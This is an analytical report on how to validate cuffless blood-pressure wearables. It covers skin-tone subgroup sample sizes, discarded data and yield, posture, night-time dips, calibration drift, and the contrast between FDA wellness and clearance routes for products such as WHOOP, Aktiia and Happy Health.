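The fake wristband repeats its calibration reading and doesn't use its sensor, so its errors don't depend on skin tone. A breakdown of its results by skin tone would therefore show no disparity.

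The four devices compared earlier, each using a share *w* of its sensor's signal, show how this affects real sensors. Suppose the sensor's random error doubles on dark skin, from an SD of 9 mmHg to 18. In the resting test, the SDs are:

| Device | *w* | SD of error, light skin (mmHg) | SD of error, dark skin (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake wristband | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on small changes | 0.31 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
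| Trained on medium changes | 0.64 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Trained on large changes | 0.83 | 7.6 | 15.0 |

The devices that respond most to blood pressure show the largest gap, and the ones that respond least look fair.

A network could hide the gap by relying less on a signal it recognises as noisy. For the third device, the best value of *w* on dark skin would be 0.31 instead of 0.64, which would lower the resting SD from 11.7 to 6.9, close to the 6.2 on light skin. But if a drug then lowered the wearer's pressure by 15 mmHg, the device would show a fall of 9.6 mmHg on light skin and 4.6 on dark skin. Only a test with real changes in pressure, scored separately by skin tone, would reveal this. The FDA's change test could do so, since the agency recommends using the same study population for all the tests. But it scores only the people whose pressure changed enough, so the skin-tone bands would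 be smaller than in the resting test, and some might be much smaller.

### What 21 people per band can detect

A quarter of 85 is about 21 people. To compare the average errors of two bands of *n* people each, investigators can work out the smallest true difference that they would probably notice:

$$\text{difference} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SD \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

*SD* is the spread of errors from person to person within a skin-tone band. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With an SD of 8 mmHg and 21 people per band, the smallest detectable difference between two bands is about 7 mmHg. To detect a difference of 3 mmHg, the study would need about 110 people per band, or 330 across the three bands.

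More accurate devices need fewer people. The last column of this table applies the stricter approach of the oximeter draft, in which the manufacturer has to show that the difference is less than a limit. No such limit exists for blood pressure, so the table uses 5 mmHg and assumes that the true difference is zero:

| SD between people (mmHg) | Smallest difference that 21 per band can detect (mmHg) | People per band to detect 3 mmHg | People per band to show a difference under 5 mmHg |
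|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 44 | 22 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 86 | 42 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 112 | 54 |

These figures are for one comparison between two bands. Checking all three pairs of bands takes more people.

Differences in scatter are even harder to detect. With 21 people per band, investigators would reliably detect a difference only if one band's SD were nearly twice another's. They would often miss the difference in the device above, which has an SD of 10 in the darkest band and 6 elsewhere.

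An error of 3 mmHg hardly matters in a single reading, but a consistent error of that size would shift the readings of everyone in the affected group relative to the threshold for hypertension. A watch that read 3 mmHg too low on dark skin would fail to alert some people whose true systolic pressure was just above 140 mmHg.

### Should each skin-tone band have to pass?

The simplest remedy is to apply the existing limits to each skin-tone band separately. Even with 21 people per band, the wristband with the +8 mmHg bias would almost always fail, because its average error in the affected band would exceed the 5 mmHg limit.

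Applying criterion 2 to each skin-tone band separately would also fail good devices. A monitor with no mean error and a true SD of 6 mmHg almost always meets the criterion in a study of 85 people. In a band of 21 people, the measured SD varies so much by chance that the same monitor would meet it only about 82% of the time. Its chance of passing in all three bands would be about 56%. Manufacturers would have reason to object, and those that reran a failed study would gain an advantage.

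The FDA's cuffless draft recommends 85 people for each special population, but it lists skin pigmentation as a demographic characteristic instead, and says only that a larger sample "may be needed". Treating each of the three Monk bands as a special population would be fairer, but it would take 255 people instead of 85 for a device intended for healthy adults under 50. With an SD of 8 mmHg, 85 people per band could detect a difference of about 3.4 mmHg between two bands.

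A study of a watch with a broader claim might need few extra participants to compare skin tones. The watch for adults of all ages described earlier already needs 340 participants in four populations. If each population met the skin-tone quota, the study would have 85 people in each band. Investigators could keep scoring the four populations separately and add one comparison of skin tones across all of them. BIHS's proposed second stage of about 400 people would also be large enough if it had skin-tone quotas, which would give about 100 people per band.

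Recruitment may be harder than it appears from the numbers. Neither the Delft nor the Osaka team enrolled anyone they recorded as Fitzpatrick V or VI, so teams like theirs would probably need partner clinics elsewhere. BIHS accepts that early studies will need significant investment and suggests that samples could shrink later if skin tone proves to have a negligible effect. That order makes sense, because a large study is needed first to justify smaller samples.

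Manufacturers that don't want to pay for the larger study could accept a more limited label. The FDA's oximeter draft recommends a prominent statement on devices that perform comparably across skin tones, so buyers can notice when it is missing. The cuffless draft has no equivalent, so a watch tested on 22 people with dark skin and one tested on 85 could carry the same label.

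## Does accuracy hold during movement, in other postures and weeks after calibration?

Accuracy usually does not hold under these conditions. An optical bracelet that met the ISO limits on seated people had errors with an SD of 12.5 mmHg when people stood still, and some wearables give no reading during vigorous movement. Published errors stay fairly steady in the weeks after calibration, but many people's resting pressure does too, so a steady error is weak evidence that the sensor is still tracking blood pressure.

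### How movement, strap pressure and cold distort the signal

If the pulse makes up 1% of the light that returns to the sensor, a slight shift of the sensor that changes the steady part by 1% produces a signal as large as a heartbeat. Walking causes such shifts with each step. At 110 steps a minute, they may come about as often as the walker's heartbeats, so a filter that removes them can also remove the pulse.

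A strap acts like a weak cuff. Tightening it brings the artery closer to the point where the pulse is largest in oscillometry, so the pulse grows even though the person's blood pressure hasn't changed. Cold weather shrinks the pulse, as ice water does, while the detector's noise stays the same.

Wearables deal with most of this by discarding data. The software first sorts each stretch of data by how much the wrist moved, using an accelerometer to measure acceleration and a gyroscope to measure rotation. Alysis-001 counts 10 seconds of stillness as rest, slow walking or hand gestures as light activity, and fast walking, running or stair climbing as vigorous activity. It gives no estimate during vigorous activity.

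A second filter scores the optical signal itself. In the Aurora project, Microsoft's researchers scored each 15-second stretch on artefacts, noise and how similar its pulses were, and dropped stretches below a threshold. Such a score could also mark down an irregular heartbeat, because its pulses really do differ.

### What the discarded data hides

Discarding data is a problem for an auditor because the published error then describes only the moments that the software accepted.

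Aktiia's bracelet records only after the wrist has been still for 30 seconds. *Aktiia cuffless blood pressure monitor yields equivalent daytime blood pressure measurements* compared a week of its readings with 24 hours of ambulatory monitoring and found significantly lower heart rates with the bracelet than with the cuff. The paper presents this as an advantage because the bracelet measures people under more suitable conditions. That is fair if the aim is a resting value, but doctors judge a daytime average against thresholds for ambulatory cuffs, which inflate on schedule regardless of what the wearer has been doing.

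The study also found no significant difference between the two devices' average daytime pressures. If the bracelet sampled calmer moments, accurate readings should have been somewhat lower than the cuff's, so the averages may agree partly because errors cancelled out.

Hongyo and colleagues tested the effect of selection directly by scoring Alysis-001 twice, once with readings from a still arm only and once with light activity included. The average systolic pressures, in mmHg, were:

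| | Ambulatory cuff | Alysis-001, arm still | Alysis-001, light activity included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 131.3 | 128.9 | 129.8 |
| Asleep | 114.5 | 116.3 | 116.9 |
| Fall during sleep | 16.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 |

Including readings from light activity reduced the 2.4 mmHg waking gap by about 0.9 mmHg, consistent with the stricter rule missing moments of higher pressure. But the selection of readings explains little of the understated overnight fall. Nearly half of that shortfall comes from the night, when the software read too high even though the arm was still.

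Hongyo and colleagues report that the cuff and the wristband supplied similar numbers of readings. However, each wristband reading they counted is a half-hour average of up to 30 one-minute estimates. Unless the software requires a minimum number of estimates, a half-hour with one usable minute counts as much as a half-hour with 30.

A device's yield is the share of time for which it gives a reading. Van Vliet and colleagues don't report the CardioWatch's yield, but we can estimate it roughly from their numbers. In the 24-hour part of RECAMO, a cuff that inflated every half hour on 40 people could have produced 1,920 comparisons. The team obtained 987, or 51%. Failed cuff readings probably caused some of the gaps. In the 28-day part, 150 people supplied 4,037 of a possible 4,200 daily comparisons, or 96%. This figure is probably higher because people sit still to take a home cuff reading.

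Even the 96% leaves out the people for whom the device worked worst. The investigators replaced 13 participants in the 28-day group, about 8% of those who started, because most of their optical data was poor or had been lost through Wi-Fi problems. Buyers of the wristband could have the same problems.

Yield also differs between products. *Performance of wearable watch-type home blood pressure measurement devices* found that two wearables, BPro and Heartisans, had more than five times an Omron device's odds of failure. If the Omron device failed 5% of the time, the other two would fail about 22% of the time.

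### A device that reports on 60% of the day

Suppose a wristband gives readings for 60% of the day, and those readings have no mean error and an SD of 6 mmHg. It meets criterion 1. Nobody knows its error for the other 40%, because it has no output to compare. For the whole day to stay within the limit of 8, the SD in the missing part could be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2 - 0.6 \times 6^2}{0.4}} \approx 10.3$$

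The bracelet already exceeded that when people were merely standing. If the wristband's SD in the missing 40% would be 15, its result depends on how strictly the maker sets the quality threshold:

| Share of the day with a reading | SD of error (mmHg) | Criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | Pass |
| 70% | 7.9 | Pass |
| 80% | 9.1 | Fail |
| 100% | 10.6 | Fail |

Every row uses the same sensor and model, so a developer can get a better score by rejecting more of the signal.

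Even a wristband that makes no errors can understate daytime blood pressure if it reads only while the wearer is still. Suppose a woman is still for 60% of her waking day, with an average systolic pressure of 128 mmHg, and active for the rest, with an average of 150 mmHg. Her true daytime average is 137 mmHg, above the usual ambulatory threshold of 135 mmHg, but the wristband would show 128 mmHg.

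Requiring a minimum yield would stop developers from scoring only the easy part of the day. By long-standing consensus in ambulatory monitoring, a 24-hour cuff recording is satisfactory only if at least 70% of the expected readings succeed. The same rule would reject the wristband at its original setting and force its maker to include harder periods in the score.

A single 24-hour minimum would still be too lenient, because a device that worked throughout eight hours of sleep and for 55% of the waking day would reach 70%. Separate minimums for sleeping, sitting, standing and walking would be more informative, and the protocol could let makers omit walking if they state this on the label.

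The count of missing readings also has to be fair to the device. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* describes a trial of the CART BP Pro, a Korean ring, that excluded seven people because the reference cuff gave too few readings and four because the ring did. Investigators should therefore count readings the device misses against it, whether or not the cuff worked at that moment, and report the cuff's failures separately.

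Weeks of wear can make up for low yield in a given posture only if readings are missing at random. A bracelet that never measures its wearer on the stairs will still have no such readings after a year.

### The height of the wrist

Blood has weight, so pressure is higher in an artery below the heart and lower in one above it. The difference is the density of blood times gravity times the height. For one centimetre:

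$$1060\ \text{kg/m}^3 \times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.01\ \text{m} \approx 104\ \text{Pa} \approx 0.78\ \text{mmHg}$$

Lowering the wrist by 20 cm, the distance in the European position test, raises the blood pressure there by nearly 16 mmHg. Doctors want the pressure at heart level, so a device that perfectly measured the pressure in the lowered wrist would give them the wrong number.

Alysis-001 corrects for this using the tilt of the arm and the user's height. Tilt alone can't determine how high the forearm is, since a forearm has the same tilt lying flat on a desk as on the lap.

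Height can also make a poor device look good in the sleep test. Suppose a wristband shows half of every change in wrist pressure, and its wearers' wrists are on average 20 cm below the heart by day and level with it in bed. The wristband's own fall then includes half of the 16 mmHg due to height. With the average fall of 16.8 mmHg in the Alysis-001 study, it would show

$$0.5 \times (16.8 + 16) = 16.4$$

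The mean error is 0.4 mmHg and the correlation is perfect. If the true falls have an SD of 13.1 mmHg, as they did in that study, the SD of the error is 6.6 mmHg. The wristband therefore meets all three limits, yet it would show a fall of 8 mmHg in someone whose pressure didn't fall, and it would show only half the effect of a drug. The position test would reveal this fault, because lowering the wrist by 20 cm would change the reading by 8 mmHg.

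The fake wristband that repeats its calibration reading passes the position test because its display never changes. A good result on that test could therefore come from a device that corrects for height or from a sensor that responds to very little.

Sola, Vybornova and colleagues (2021) found in *Validation of the optical Aktiia bracelet in different body positions* that when seated people moved the wrist from heart level to the lap, the bracelet's average systolic error went from +0.5 to −3.0 mmHg. The researchers, half of whom worked for Aktiia, expected a rise of 20 mmHg if wrist height affected the readings, and concluded that it doesn't. They put the lap about 50 cm below the heart, which would add 39 mmHg. The 20 mmHg they expected corresponds to about 26 cm, which is a more likely distance.

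Either way, the pressure in the wrist rose by 20 mmHg or more and the bracelet did not show it. Aktiia can reasonably reply that lowering the wrist changes pressure only locally, while a rise at the heart affects the whole arterial tree and the waves that reflect within it. If the algorithm relies on these wider effects, it could be insensitive to wrist height and still track blood pressure. The bracelet's performance during sleep and drug treatment is better evidence of whether it does.

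### Lying down and standing up

The same study is one of the few to test the accuracy of a marketed wearable in several postures. Ninety-one people came to a hospital in Lausanne four times over a month. At each visit, two observers measured blood pressure by stethoscope on the left arm while the bracelet recorded light from the right wrist for 30 seconds. Participants had calibrated the bracelet while seated on the first day.

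| Posture | Share of recordings the software could use | Comparisons | Systolic error, mean ± SD (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, wrist at heart level | over 70% | 335 | 0.5 ± 7.8 |
| Sitting, wrist on the lap | 62% | 177 | −3.0 ± 6.1 |
| Lying | over 70% | 146 | −2.4 ± 10.2 |
| Standing still | 45% | 73 | −0.6 ± 12.5 |

Only the first row is the ordinary validation posture, and its results just meet criterion 1. As Sola and colleagues point out, there is no pass mark for the other rows. Standing gave the worst accuracy and the lowest yield. The researchers had asked people not to move, but suspect that small movements spoiled the signal. They think that when the wrist was on the lap, blood pooled in the veins and weakened the pulse.

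The team gives two possible explanations for the larger errors. People were seated during calibration, so the algorithm may carry an offset into other postures. The listeners may also be less accurate when the person isn't seated, because changes in the tone of the upper-arm artery affect the sounds. To guard against this, the team compared each change in the listeners' readings with the change on a continuous finger monitor, and discarded the reading if the two changes went in opposite directions or differed by 10 mmHg or more.

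Errors in the reference readings are unlikely to explain the whole result. For the bracelet's own errors to have an SD of 8 mmHg while people were standing, the listeners' errors would need an SD of 9.6 mmHg, even though the most doubtful readings had already been removed using the finger monitor. That is about twice the SD the ISO committees found for seated people.

Participants also exercised for five minutes at each visit, but the published accuracy figures cover only the still postures. Sola and colleagues argue that the exercise requirements for ambulatory monitors do not apply, because the bracelet doesn't measure during exercise or for several seconds after it. The claim that it "works around the clock" therefore covers hours in which nobody tested it. Protocols could close this gap by requiring exercise testing for any device advertised as monitoring blood pressure during daily activity.

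### Accuracy through a day and a night

Daily life combines all these problems. Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, used the Aurora recordings from 483 people who wore an ECG, a PPG sensor and an ambulatory cuff for 24 hours. They trained a model of many small decision trees on seven features, including pulse arrival time, heart rate and arm angle, and tested it on people whose data were not used in training. The model estimated blood pressure without a cuff reading from the wearer.

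| | Systolic MAE (mmHg) | Systolic error, mean ± SD | Diastolic MAE | Diastolic error, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.3 | −3.1 ± 17.9 | 9.5 | −1.7 ± 11.8 |
| Night | 14.2 | 2.8 ± 17.5 | 10.1 | 2.8 ± 12.4 |

The reference readings had an SD of 20.0 mmHg, so always guessing the average would have given errors only about a tenth larger than the model's. The model also read too low by day and too high by night, so it understated the average night-time fall by about 6 mmHg.

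Shen and colleagues filled gaps from failed recordings or detached sensors with earlier data, so their count of readings doesn't show how often the sensors failed. They also list another model, trained on daily-life recordings and personal details from 500 Aurora participants, that had a systolic MAE of 11.4 mmHg and an SD of 14.5 mmHg, far above the limit. A third model had an MAE of 6.1 mmHg, but it also used readings taken in the clinic, where pressure varies less.

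In *Evaluation of the ability of a commercially available cuffless wearable device*, Tan, Gnanenthiran and colleagues (2023) tested the bracelet that Aktiia sells. In Athens and Perth, 41 people wore it for 6 to 12 days, with a 24-hour cuff recording at the start and usually another at the end. Average daytime readings were close, at 128 mmHg for the bracelet and 127 for the cuff, but at night the bracelet averaged 124 and the cuff 108.

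The participants' average clinic reading was 130 mmHg. A device that only repeated a clinic calibration would have shown about 130 day and night, and the bracelet's 128 and 124 are not far from that. The bracelet's daytime accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it tracked changes in blood pressure. Its readings began to diverge from the cuff's in the evening, a few hours before people fell asleep.

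Set beside the two devices that passed the European sleep test, the difference is large:

| Device | People | Systolic fall by the cuff (mmHg) | Fall by the device (mmHg) | People with a normal or large fall whom the device labelled as having a small one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART BP Pro ring | 35 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 8 of 26 |
| Alysis-001 wristband | 78 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 12 of 48 |
| Aktiia bracelet | 41 | 19.7 | 4.8 | at least 33 of 34 |

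(Tan and colleagues required a fall of more than 10% in both systolic and diastolic pressure, a stricter rule than the other two teams used.)

The bracelet labelled 40 of the 41 people as having too small a fall in blood pressure during sleep, while the cuff labelled seven. A likely cause is an algorithm that stays close to the calibration reading, which works well in a resting test. Movement can't be the cause, because sleepers lie still and the optical signal should be at its best.

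Other evidence suggests that the bracelet understates the night-time fall in blood pressure. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Aktiia's own developers in which the fall measured by the cuff was 3.4 times that measured by the bracelet. *Validation of a popular consumer-grade cuffless blood pressure device* tested the bracelet on 31 people and also found an understated fall. *Continuous assessment and research on enhanced blood pressure control* summarises a more favourable comparison by Almeida and colleagues, who judged the bracelet's values comparable to ambulatory monitoring despite systematic differences at night. That judgement is useful to someone interested in a 24-hour average, but not to a doctor who ordered the test to see what happens during sleep.

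The ring and the wristband did much better. Both were still wrong about roughly a quarter to a third of the people with a healthy fall in blood pressure, so a warning from either would need checking with a cuff.

### Drift after calibration

In the weeks after calibration, arterial tone and stiffness change, the strap sits differently, and the relationship between the sensor's signal and blood pressure shifts. Testing on the day of calibration can't detect these changes.

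Only a few small studies have measured error some time after calibration. Van Vliet and colleagues list results by Wang, Yoon, Vybornova, Miao and their respective colleagues. Vybornova's is the seated result for the Aktiia bracelet. Hove and colleagues brought back 11 of their 38 volunteers the day after calibrating an upper-arm prototype.

| Study | People | Time since calibration | Systolic error, mean ± SD (mmHg) |
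|---|---|---|---|
| Hove | 38 | Same day | 0.3 ± 8.7 |
| Hove | 11 | Same day and next day together | 1.9 ± 9.2 |
| Vybornova | 86 | Four visits over a month | 0.5 ± 7.8 |
| Yoon | 15 | 4 weeks | 0.1 ± 8.8 |
| Wang | 30 | 5 weeks | −3.4 ± 7.6 |
| Miao | 10 | 6 months | −1.3 ± 6.0 |

Error doesn't grow with time in this table, but the rows come from different devices and different people, so they can't show how any one device drifts. Exercise, stress and ice water raised the blood pressure of Hove's volunteers, which makes a harder test than sitting quietly. Miao's ten participants were healthy.

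The table also needs a baseline predictor. Tan and colleagues had 37 people wear the ambulatory cuff on two days up to 12 days apart, and the difference between their two daytime systolic averages had an SD of 7.1 mmHg. A device that displayed the first day's average on the second day would therefore have met the SD limit of 8 mmHg. Single readings vary more than daytime averages, so repeating one calibration reading would do somewhat worse. An SD of 7.6 to 8.8 mmHg after four or five weeks is about what one would expect from a device that always displayed its calibration reading.

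Pooling visits can hide drift as well. Suppose a device's error has an SD of 5 mmHg on the day of calibration and 6.6, 8.3 and 10 at three later visits, with as many people drifting up as down. The pooled SD is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2 + 6.6^2 + 8.3^2 + 10^2}{4}} \approx 7.7$$

The device passes when its visits are pooled, although it was outside the limit at both of the last two. The Aktiia figures for each posture also pool four visits. Scoring the last day separately, as RECAMO did, avoids the problem.

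Days since calibration may be the wrong measure of drift. Tan and colleagues also recruited eight people whose doctors had increased their blood pressure medication, but two dropped out and three had no bracelet readings. In the remaining three, the home cuff showed an average systolic fall of 19.7 mmHg over the next two weeks, while the bracelet showed a fall of 1.0 mmHg. Three people are too few for a firm estimate, but the pattern was the same in each. The bracelet underestimated the fall by nearly 19 mmHg less than a month after calibration, even though seated accuracy figures from a month-long study had been reassuring.

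If a device's readings stay close to its calibration reading, a label promising 28 days of accuracy would be correct for people whose blood pressure is stable but wrong for people who start a new drug, unless the label also told them to recalibrate after every change of medication.

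## Which wearable claims must be validated, and what happens when the software changes?

In the United States, the FDA reviews a wearable's accuracy only if the company sells it as a medical device. Since January 2026, companies have been able to show blood pressure in mmHg without that review if they present it as wellness information. They still have to validate the readings, but they choose the test and don't have to publish the results. A later software update can replace the model they tested.

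### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights, which uses overnight sensor data to estimate systolic and diastolic pressure once a day. Users calibrate it with a reading from an ordinary cuff. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* reproduces WHOOP's disclaimer, which told users not to delay or change medical care based on the estimates.

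WHOOP had not sought the FDA's permission. It met the agency twice that month and argued that the feature wasn't a medical device, because it wasn't for diagnosing or treating anything. It also argued that the feature was exempt because Congress had changed the definition of a device in 2016 to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease.

The FDA rejected both arguments in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It argued mainly that a blood pressure figure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of any disclaimer. The agency noted that it already clears monitors whose labels never mention hypertension. It also objected to WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights and to a gauge that coloured readings green, yellow or orange. It had evidence that some people were using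 the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The letter also explains how a wrong reading could harm a patient. If a person with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home and high ones at the doctor's office, the doctor may attribute the high readings to nerves (white coat hypertension) and leave the patient untreated. A device whose readings stay close to its calibration reading could cause this if the wearer's pressure later rose.

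SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports, however, that the FDA had not questioned the accuracy of WHOOP's estimates and that the company stood by them. WHOOP said it had trained the model on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 members and then validated it against clinical readings. That is about three nights per person, which gives a model little chance to learn how one person's pressure changes over months.

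Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025) reported that WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach" and pointed out that the FDA allows heart rate and breathing rate as wellness features. In August the company refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

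Some outsiders also thought the agency had gone too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called its approach aggressive. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, argued that by the FDA's logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is associated with diagnosing obesity. She also criticized WHOOP. She thought the phrase "medical-grade" was fatal to its case, and that a product that needs a medical device to calibrate it probably functions as a medical device itself. She also noted that WHOOP sold the feature only in its top subscription tier, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared.

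The comparison with a scale is stronger as a legal argument than as an argument about accuracy. A scale takes a new measurement each time, and anyone can check it with an object of known weight. WHOOP's users can check their blood pressure estimate only with a cuff, and the two may agree mainly because the estimate was calibrated with cuff readings.

### When may a wearable show blood pressure without clearance?

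The FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows a product to estimate blood pressure with a non-invasive sensor, without clearance, if the output is solely for wellness and the product meets six conditions:

1. It is non-invasive and not an implant.
2. It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
3. Its purpose is not to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease.
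4. It is not a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised.
5. Nothing in its claims, functions or outputs prompts or guides specific clinical action.
6. It shows no values that mimic clinical ones unless testing has validated them.

A product that meets these conditions may display values, ranges and trends and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist device that measures blood pressure by PPG to assess activity and recovery, provided the company has validated the values.

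The product loses this status if its label, advertising, interface or functions mention a disease or a diagnostic threshold, claim clinical accuracy or equivalence to a cleared device, or indicate that it is meant to diagnose, screen for, monitor or manage a disease. It also loses the status if it issues alerts that call for clinical action or offers treatment guidance.

The wearable may still suggest a visit to a doctor. At a town hall for industry, FDA official Aneesh Deoras explained that a clinical threshold may trigger a notification, but the notification must not state the number, name the disease, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal. This partly answers Karow's complaint that the policy did not address colour coding. A watch could therefore send a message whenever its estimate passed 140 mmHg, without explaining the threshold to the wearer.

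The sixth condition is the only one about accuracy. Deoras said the policy sets "no specific requirements for validation". Companies can rely on their own testing or on a journal article, and the FDA encourages them to consult existing guidance and standards. If the results aren't public, the FDA may ask for a summary.

So the company can choose an easy test, such as a resting test a few minutes after calibration, which even the fake wristband that repeats its calibration reading can pass. The FDA's draft for cuffless devices, published the same month, includes a test of large pressure changes that would expose the fake wristband, but a wellness company doesn't have to run it. The FDA could reject the company's evidence only if it asked to see it.

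A company that tests its device in a demanding study can publish the results in a journal, but it can't advertise the device as clinically accurate without losing its wellness status. Buyers comparing packaging therefore couldn't tell it from a device tested in an easier study.

The FDA also does not intend to enforce its other device rules on these products, including those on registration, manufacturing quality and reporting malfunctions or injuries. If a low reading delays someone's treatment, the FDA would not expect the company to report it. The agency cautions that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

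Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the policy as a departure from the agency's 2025 position. In the warning letter, the FDA had stated that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", partly because it actively regulates blood pressure monitors. The revised policy still advises considering whether the agency regulates similar products, but it lists the PPG wristband among its low-risk examples. Whether a product counts as low-risk now depends largely on what its maker claims for it.

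One argument for this policy is that a cheap estimate may send some people with undiagnosed hypertension to a doctor. The policy also forbids the app to guide treatment. But a falsely low reading of 124 can still persuade someone to skip a check-up, whether or not it is labelled as wellness information, so the harm described in the warning letter remains.

WHOOP benefited on 17 June 2026, when FDA stated in a closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against Blood Pressure Insights "as modified", citing changes to the product and its labelling. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual". If so, FDA went from treating the same estimates as an illegal medical device to tolerating them as a wellness feature in eleven months, and accuracy played no part in the decision.

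Other companies did not wait for the closeout. *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that Oura and Samsung were adding blood pressure features by late May. The policy states how the FDA intends to use its discretion, so the agency could reverse it without a new law.

### Products that sought clearance

A company has to go to the FDA before selling a device for diagnosis or monitoring. Cuffless monitors are Class II devices, the middle tier of risk (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA drafts guidance on cuffless blood pressure measuring devices*). The usual route is a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

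Aktiia took this route. FDA cleared its G0 system on 2 July 2025, twelve days before the WHOOP letter, according to the agency's *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology*. The company sells it as the Hilo Band, and users still have to calibrate it. Clearance does not establish that the band tracks changes in blood pressure well, and an earlier Aktiia bracelet barely registered the effect of new medication in the three patients Tan and colleagues could follow.

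Biozen's BP1000, cleared in May 2026, is "cuffless" in a different sense. The user presses a fingertip on the sensors, following a target in an app, until the pressure closes the artery (Debbarma, 2026, *Biozen secures FDA 510(k) clearance for BP1000 device*). This pressure replaces the cuff's, and the device needs no calibration. The argument for testing cuffs on 85 resting people applies fairly well to the BP1000, because every reading starts with force applied to the artery.

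The Happy Health ring is closer to what people want from a wearable, since it measures passively and without calibration. The FDA cleared it on 3 September 2026, according to Innolitics' *Happy Health Blood Pressure Monitor (K254000)* (2026), a copy of the agency's database entry, though reports of the clearance appeared in October. The entry gives the classification and date but no test results.

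The available details of the test come from *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026), which reports a trial on 85 patients with arterial lines. The design's strengths are that the ring had no calibration reading to repeat and couldn't share a cuff's errors with the reference. However, Yesil gives neither the mean error nor the SD, so readers can't tell by how much the ring passed. He credits the ring with catching rises in pressure at night, but a trial on patients with arterial lines would not establish this for people asleep at home. He accepts that the ring's long-term use in daily life is unproven.

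The Signal Ring, which the start-up Vital Signals put on pre-order in July 2026 for $399, makes a similar promise without clearance. In *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise*, Vargas (2026) advised readers to keep their arm cuffs because the company had not published its clinical results. Lazovsky, writing in Russian for Lifehacker, reports that the developers claim the ring is as accurate as a classic cuff and aim it mainly at people with hypertension or a high risk of it. If Vital Signals makes those claims in its own advertising, it would seem to break two of the FDA's conditions for a wellness product, which forbid claiming clinical equivalence and naming a disease.

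The company told journalists that it had tested its algorithms on thousands of people, and a medical version is in trials at four centres, including Stanford. But some readings at a press demonstration were wrong, and the founder, Tom Moss, thought a poor fit was probably the cause. If so, that is a reason for more testing, with quotas for finger size like those for arm size in ISO 81060-2.

### The British claims ladder

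The British and Irish Hypertension Society has proposed that the evidence needed for a product should depend on what it shows its user. The society sums up the principle behind its four-level claims ladder as "Say only what you can prove."

| Rung | What the user sees | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness | No mmHg values and no medical inference | Users understand the product | A sleep tracker |
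| Risk alert | A warning of possible hypertension, to confirm with a cuff over 7 days or with 24-hour monitoring | Share of cases caught, share of false alarms, number of alerts, and how many users complete the check | Apple's hypertension notifications |
| Measurement | Systolic and diastolic values for decisions | Mean error and SD against a validated cuff, results by skin tone, age, weight, treatment and heart rhythm, and checks for drift | Aktiia G0, Biozen BP1000 |
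| 24-hour | Day and night averages and the fall during sleep | Agreement with a 24-hour cuff, missing data, effects of movement, stability of calibration | Happy Health ring, if doctors use it to replace ambulatory monitoring |

A product that automates treatment would sit above all four and need a study of its effect on patients.

Blood Pressure Insights doesn't fit clearly on any rung. It shows mmHg, so it isn't a wellness product by the British definition, but WHOOP tells users not to base decisions on the figures. The society's plain-English version of the ladder is clearer because its third rung covers any product that shows blood pressure numbers. Under that version, WHOOP would have to give the public an error analysis by subgroup and a check for drift, neither of which the American policy requires.

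The Signal Ring would also rank higher on the ladder than its seller might want, because it collects data day and night and shows changes during sleep. Its evidence would therefore have to include a comparison with 24-hour cuff monitoring. The Aktiia bracelet did badly in that comparison in Tan and colleagues' study, so it could hold the third rung at best.

Judging a product by what it displays stops companies from using the easiest way around a rule, which is to change the wording and keep the number. But the ladder has no pass marks, and companies can ignore it because the society is not a regulator. The briefing is also inconsistent, because an earlier passage describes wellness devices as ones that may indicate a risk of hypertension, while the ladder puts devices that do this on the second rung.

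Medical advice in the US is stricter than either system. The 2025 high blood pressure guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology advises against relying on cuffless devices for diagnosis or treatment until they are more precise and reliable. A cleared device can therefore be legal to sell for a use that the guideline still advises against.

### A study validates one version

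A validation study tests one combination of sensor, firmware (the software built into the device) and model. Companies can replace the firmware and model overnight. Even a change to the signal filters, window length or quality threshold can alter the device's error.

Updates also make trends harder to interpret. If an update lowers everyone's estimate by 5 mmHg in the week that someone starts a drug, the drop will look like an effect of the drug.

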